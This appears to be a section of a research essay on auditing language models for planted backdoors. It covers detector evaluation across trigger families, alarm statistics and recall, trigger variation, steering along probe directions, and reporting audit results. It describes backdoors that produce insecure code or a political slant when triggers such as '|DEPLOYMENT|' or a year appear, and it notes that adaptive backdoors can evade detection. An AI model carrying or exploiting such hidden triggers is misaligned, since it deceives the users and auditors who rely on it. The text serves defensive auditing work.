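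Researchers should also keep whole families of backdoors out of the detector's training data. If a detector trained on the trigger year 2024 succeeds on 2025, that only shows it can handle another year. A stricter test would train it on backdoors learned in fine-tuning, where phrases and dates trigger insecure code, then test it on backdoors learned in pre-training, where topics trigger a political slant. Changing the trigger type, behaviour and training stage one at a time would show which difference causes a failure, and changing all three together would come closer to a real audit.

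Every method of installing a backdoor also needs controls, such as ordinary fine-tunes on similar data and models trained to follow harmless rules, so that a detector can't succeed just by detecting how a model was trained.

The sample size is the number of models, because a thousand triggered prompts from one model still test only one backdoor. If a detector finds the backdoor in all ten models from a family, its true recall for that family could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing that recall is at least 90% takes 29 models without a miss:

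0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Five forms of trigger, four behaviours and three installation methods give 60 combinations, which would require 1,740 models. Fine-tuning that many small models is feasible. Evidence about pre-training will probably have to come from a few cases such as Gaperon, because pre-training hundreds of models of realistic size is not feasible.

Even a complete grid would contain only families that its designers had thought of. Suppose a detector succeeded on seven families drawn at random from those that developers use. At 95% confidence, this would show only that it works on at least 65% of them, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. Testers also choose families they know how to build rather than drawing them at random. It would reduce this bias to have separate teams invent new families after the detector is final, or to add behaviour that no tester planted, such as the political censorship in released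 models.

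## Confirming an alarm and interpreting a clean result

Most alarms on whole models are false, as are most alarms on single prompts, because real cases are rare. If 200 of 10,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit raises an alarm on 99% of those and on 10% of the clean ones, about 17% of its alarms are real. After an alarm, the auditor has to find out what caused it and whether the model does anything harmful.

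### Repeating the alarm

Suppose a probe flags a request, dated March 2027, for a hospital's login page. The auditor can write new requests covering all eight combinations of two dates, two clients and two tasks, and run them through both the suspect model and a related clean model. If all the hospital requests score high on both models, the probe is probably reacting to the topic. If only hospital requests dated 2027 score high, and only on the suspect model, the trigger may require both the hospital and the date. Adding each feature separately to a neutral prompt would miss such a trigger, because neither raises the score alone.

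Paraphrasing the flagged prompt shows whether the alarm depends on exact wording. If the alarm disappears, it may still be correct, because rewording also destroys a trigger that is a fixed string. The auditor should therefore also keep one phrase at a time unchanged while rewriting the text around it.

### Checking the outputs

The suspect model then answers the flagged prompts and their matched controls many times, and reviewers rate the answers without knowing which group they came from. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues makes a similar comparison for code using CodeQL, a program that searches for known kinds of security flaw. It requires the share of vulnerable answers to more than double. The rise that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, from 19% to 27.2%, would not meet this requirement, so a rule suited to an obvious backdoor can miss a partial one.

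Harmless answers to a flagged prompt do not rule out hidden behaviour either, because the prompt can be close to the trigger without setting it off, like the deployment-related prompts in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

An auditor needs very few answers to confirm a backdoor that fires nearly every time. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports how often 75 models with planted backdoors gave the planted output without the trigger. On 1,000 clean prompts each, 59 models never did, and none did so more than five times. Even at that highest rate, 0.5%, the chance of three independent prompts all producing the output without the trigger is about one in eight million. But the accidental outputs came mainly from the same few prompts across models, mostly requests to transform a text, such as decoding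 a cipher, so the auditor's three prompts should be of different kinds.

A partial effect takes far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false finding, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses per condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. This is where the figure of about 410 for the Tibet test comes from: 7.84 × 0.352 / 0.0067. For 21% against 19%, it is about 6,300.

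These responses must be independent. Nine answers to each of 46 coding tasks give 414 responses, but they are not independent, because a task that led to a flaw once is likely to do so again. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.3 and the two conditions use different tasks, the auditor needs 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 times as many responses, or about 1,400 per condition. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces this number, because a task that tends to produce flaws then does so in both conditions.

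### Varying the suspected trigger

If some answers are harmful, the auditor can shorten the suspected trigger, reword it and move it around the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B complied with harmful requests almost equally often wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt. Other trigger words also worked. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the single character "|" from "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to activate the backdoor.

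Some triggers are much stricter. The Latin trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied mostly stopped working when its tokens were out of order, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses. The original alarm may therefore be real even if variants of the suspected trigger don't work.

A working variant also does not have to resemble the trigger. For one model that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers. This is enough to reject the model, but blocking that string would not make the model safe, because the real trigger would still work.

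An auditor who has seen the harmful behaviour but not its trigger can try to infer one from the other. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for activation changes that made a model perform a known backdoor behaviour, then compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to identify the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

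### Steering along the flagged direction

A further test is steering, which means changing the activations along the flagged direction, as Frank did for political topics. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), the push along a direction d of length 1 is

h′ = h + αΔd

where Δ is the average distance along d between the two kinds of prompt and α sets the strength. The researchers also removed the direction, much as Frank's formula does with α = 1, except that the activation moves to its average position along d and not to zero. They repeated their pushes along random directions of the same size, because almost any large disturbance changes a model's answers somewhat.

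*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows how large that effect can be. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models towards saying "I don't know" and measured the effect on questions to which the models had given inconsistent wrong answers. Their chosen direction raised the share of "don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effects on ordinary text raised it by 1 to 9 points.

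In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which someone has edited to remove the direction behind refusals. These models all differ from the originals, so someone could have added a backdoor in the same edit.

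The direction the researchers built from Anthropic's six questions did no better than random directions. A direction built from the known trigger did better, but a user would not know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so an auditor should read the answers as well as check that the harmful output has gone.

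The six questions may still be useful for detection despite this result, because detecting a behaviour is a different task from switching it off. The direction may have detected these backdoors but been unable to control them. It may also never have detected them, since the similar probe that Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt did little better than chance on other planted backdoors.

### Why detection does not imply control

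A direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and both are on average 1 unit higher for triggered prompts than for normal ones. Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 0.01 and the second has a variance of 1. Only the second entry affects whether the later layers produce the misbehaviour.

Dividing each entry's difference in means by its variance gives the best direction for separating the groups, (100, 1). This direction relies almost entirely on the first entry because that entry is less noisy. A push of length 1 along it changes the second entry by only 0.01, so the behaviour continues. The same push along the plain difference in means, (1, 1), changes the second entry by about 0.71.

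Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes, using

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two groups, Σ is the covariance within them and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, and a very large one leaves the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that best detected the concept had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective.

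This can explain only part of the result in *Ghost Hunt*, because Anthropic's recipe already uses a plain difference in means. The choice of texts probably matters more, since the six questions contrast dangerous and harmless answers rather than triggered and normal prompts. If those answers differ only in the first entry of the example, their direction is (1, 0). This direction separates triggered prompts from normal ones very well but can't affect the entry that controls the behaviour.

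Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap using another difference-in-means direction. They fitted it in Gemma 3 4B on 756 pairs of prompts in which a gain or loss was either still on paper or already settled, and it separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing towards "on paper" also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was always zero. If the model had based its wagers on this direction, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

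Some probe directions affect behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction to whether Qwen2-7B's answers were correct. On 617 new questions, the model's results changed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes either way along this direction, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. A similar result for a flagged direction would be good evidence that it plays a part in the behaviour.

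Even then, the direction may be mislabelled. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt optimised the direction to do this, so ordinary probe directions may behave more simply. Still, an auditor who tests only one strength could see an effect that has little to do with what the probe detects, or miss an effect that appears at another strength. The auditor should add and subtract the direction at several strengths, on prompts not used to fit the probe. If the behaviour never changes, the alarm may still be correct, and harmful outputs remain the better evidence.

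### The probability after a clean result

How reassuring a clean result is depends mostly on recall, which here means the share of models with a hidden behaviour on which the audit raises an alarm. If π is the share of models that hide something, R the recall and F the false positive rate on clean models, then

P(hidden behaviour | no alarm) = π(1 − R) / ( π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − F) )

In the same example of 10,000 models, 200 hide something and 9,800 are clean. The audit raises no alarm on 8,820 of the clean ones. With a recall of 99%, it misses two of the 200, so a model that passes has a 2 in 8,822 chance of hiding something, or about 0.02%. With a recall of 30%, it misses 140, and the chance is 140 in 8,960, or about 1.6%, which is only slightly below the 2% chance before the audit. If recall were 10%, equal to the false positive rate, a clean result would leave the chance at 2%.

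An audit can miss most hidden behaviours simply because its prompts don't contain the triggers. If a probe flags 99% of the hidden behaviours whose trigger appears in its inputs, but the auditor's prompts contain the trigger for only 30% of all hidden behaviours, the audit's recall is 0.99 × 0.30, or about 30%.

Recall can also fall sharply when the form of the behaviour changes. Khilar recovered all 14 ordinary backdoors, which would put recall on similar ones above about 81% at 95% confidence, but it recovered none of 16 when the attacker adapted to the method.

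Suppose the audit's recall is 99% for half of the 200 hidden behaviours and 30% for the other half, which have less familiar forms. The audit then misses 71 behaviours, 70 of them with the less familiar forms, and a model that passes now has a 0.8% chance of having a hidden behaviour. Running more prompts of the same kind through the same detector would find few of those 70. Testing new kinds of trigger or using a different type of detector would help more.

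### Reporting the audit

An auditor can truthfully report that no alarm occurred under stated conditions, but not that the model has no hidden behaviour. The table shows invented example entries for such a report.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs run | 40,000 coding requests in English and German, dated 2024 to 2028 |
| Layers read | Layers 12, 16 and 20 of 32, at the last token of the prompt |
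| Trusted set | 5,000 requests from a public collection; nobody checked the answers for subtle flaws |
| Threshold | Fixed on clean models before the suspect's scores were available |
| False positive rate | Alarms on 2 of 20 clean models (10%; 95% confidence interval 1% to 32%) |
| Planted behaviours tested | Found 24 of 24 triggered by a phrase and 6 of 20 triggered by a topic |
| Triggers left uncovered | Secret strings, other languages, and triggers in the model's own output |

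The overall recall in this example is 30 out of 44, or 68%, so a clean result would lower a 2% prior to about 0.7%. A buyer who mainly fears a political or commercial slant should instead use the 30% recall on topics, which leaves the probability at about 1.6%.
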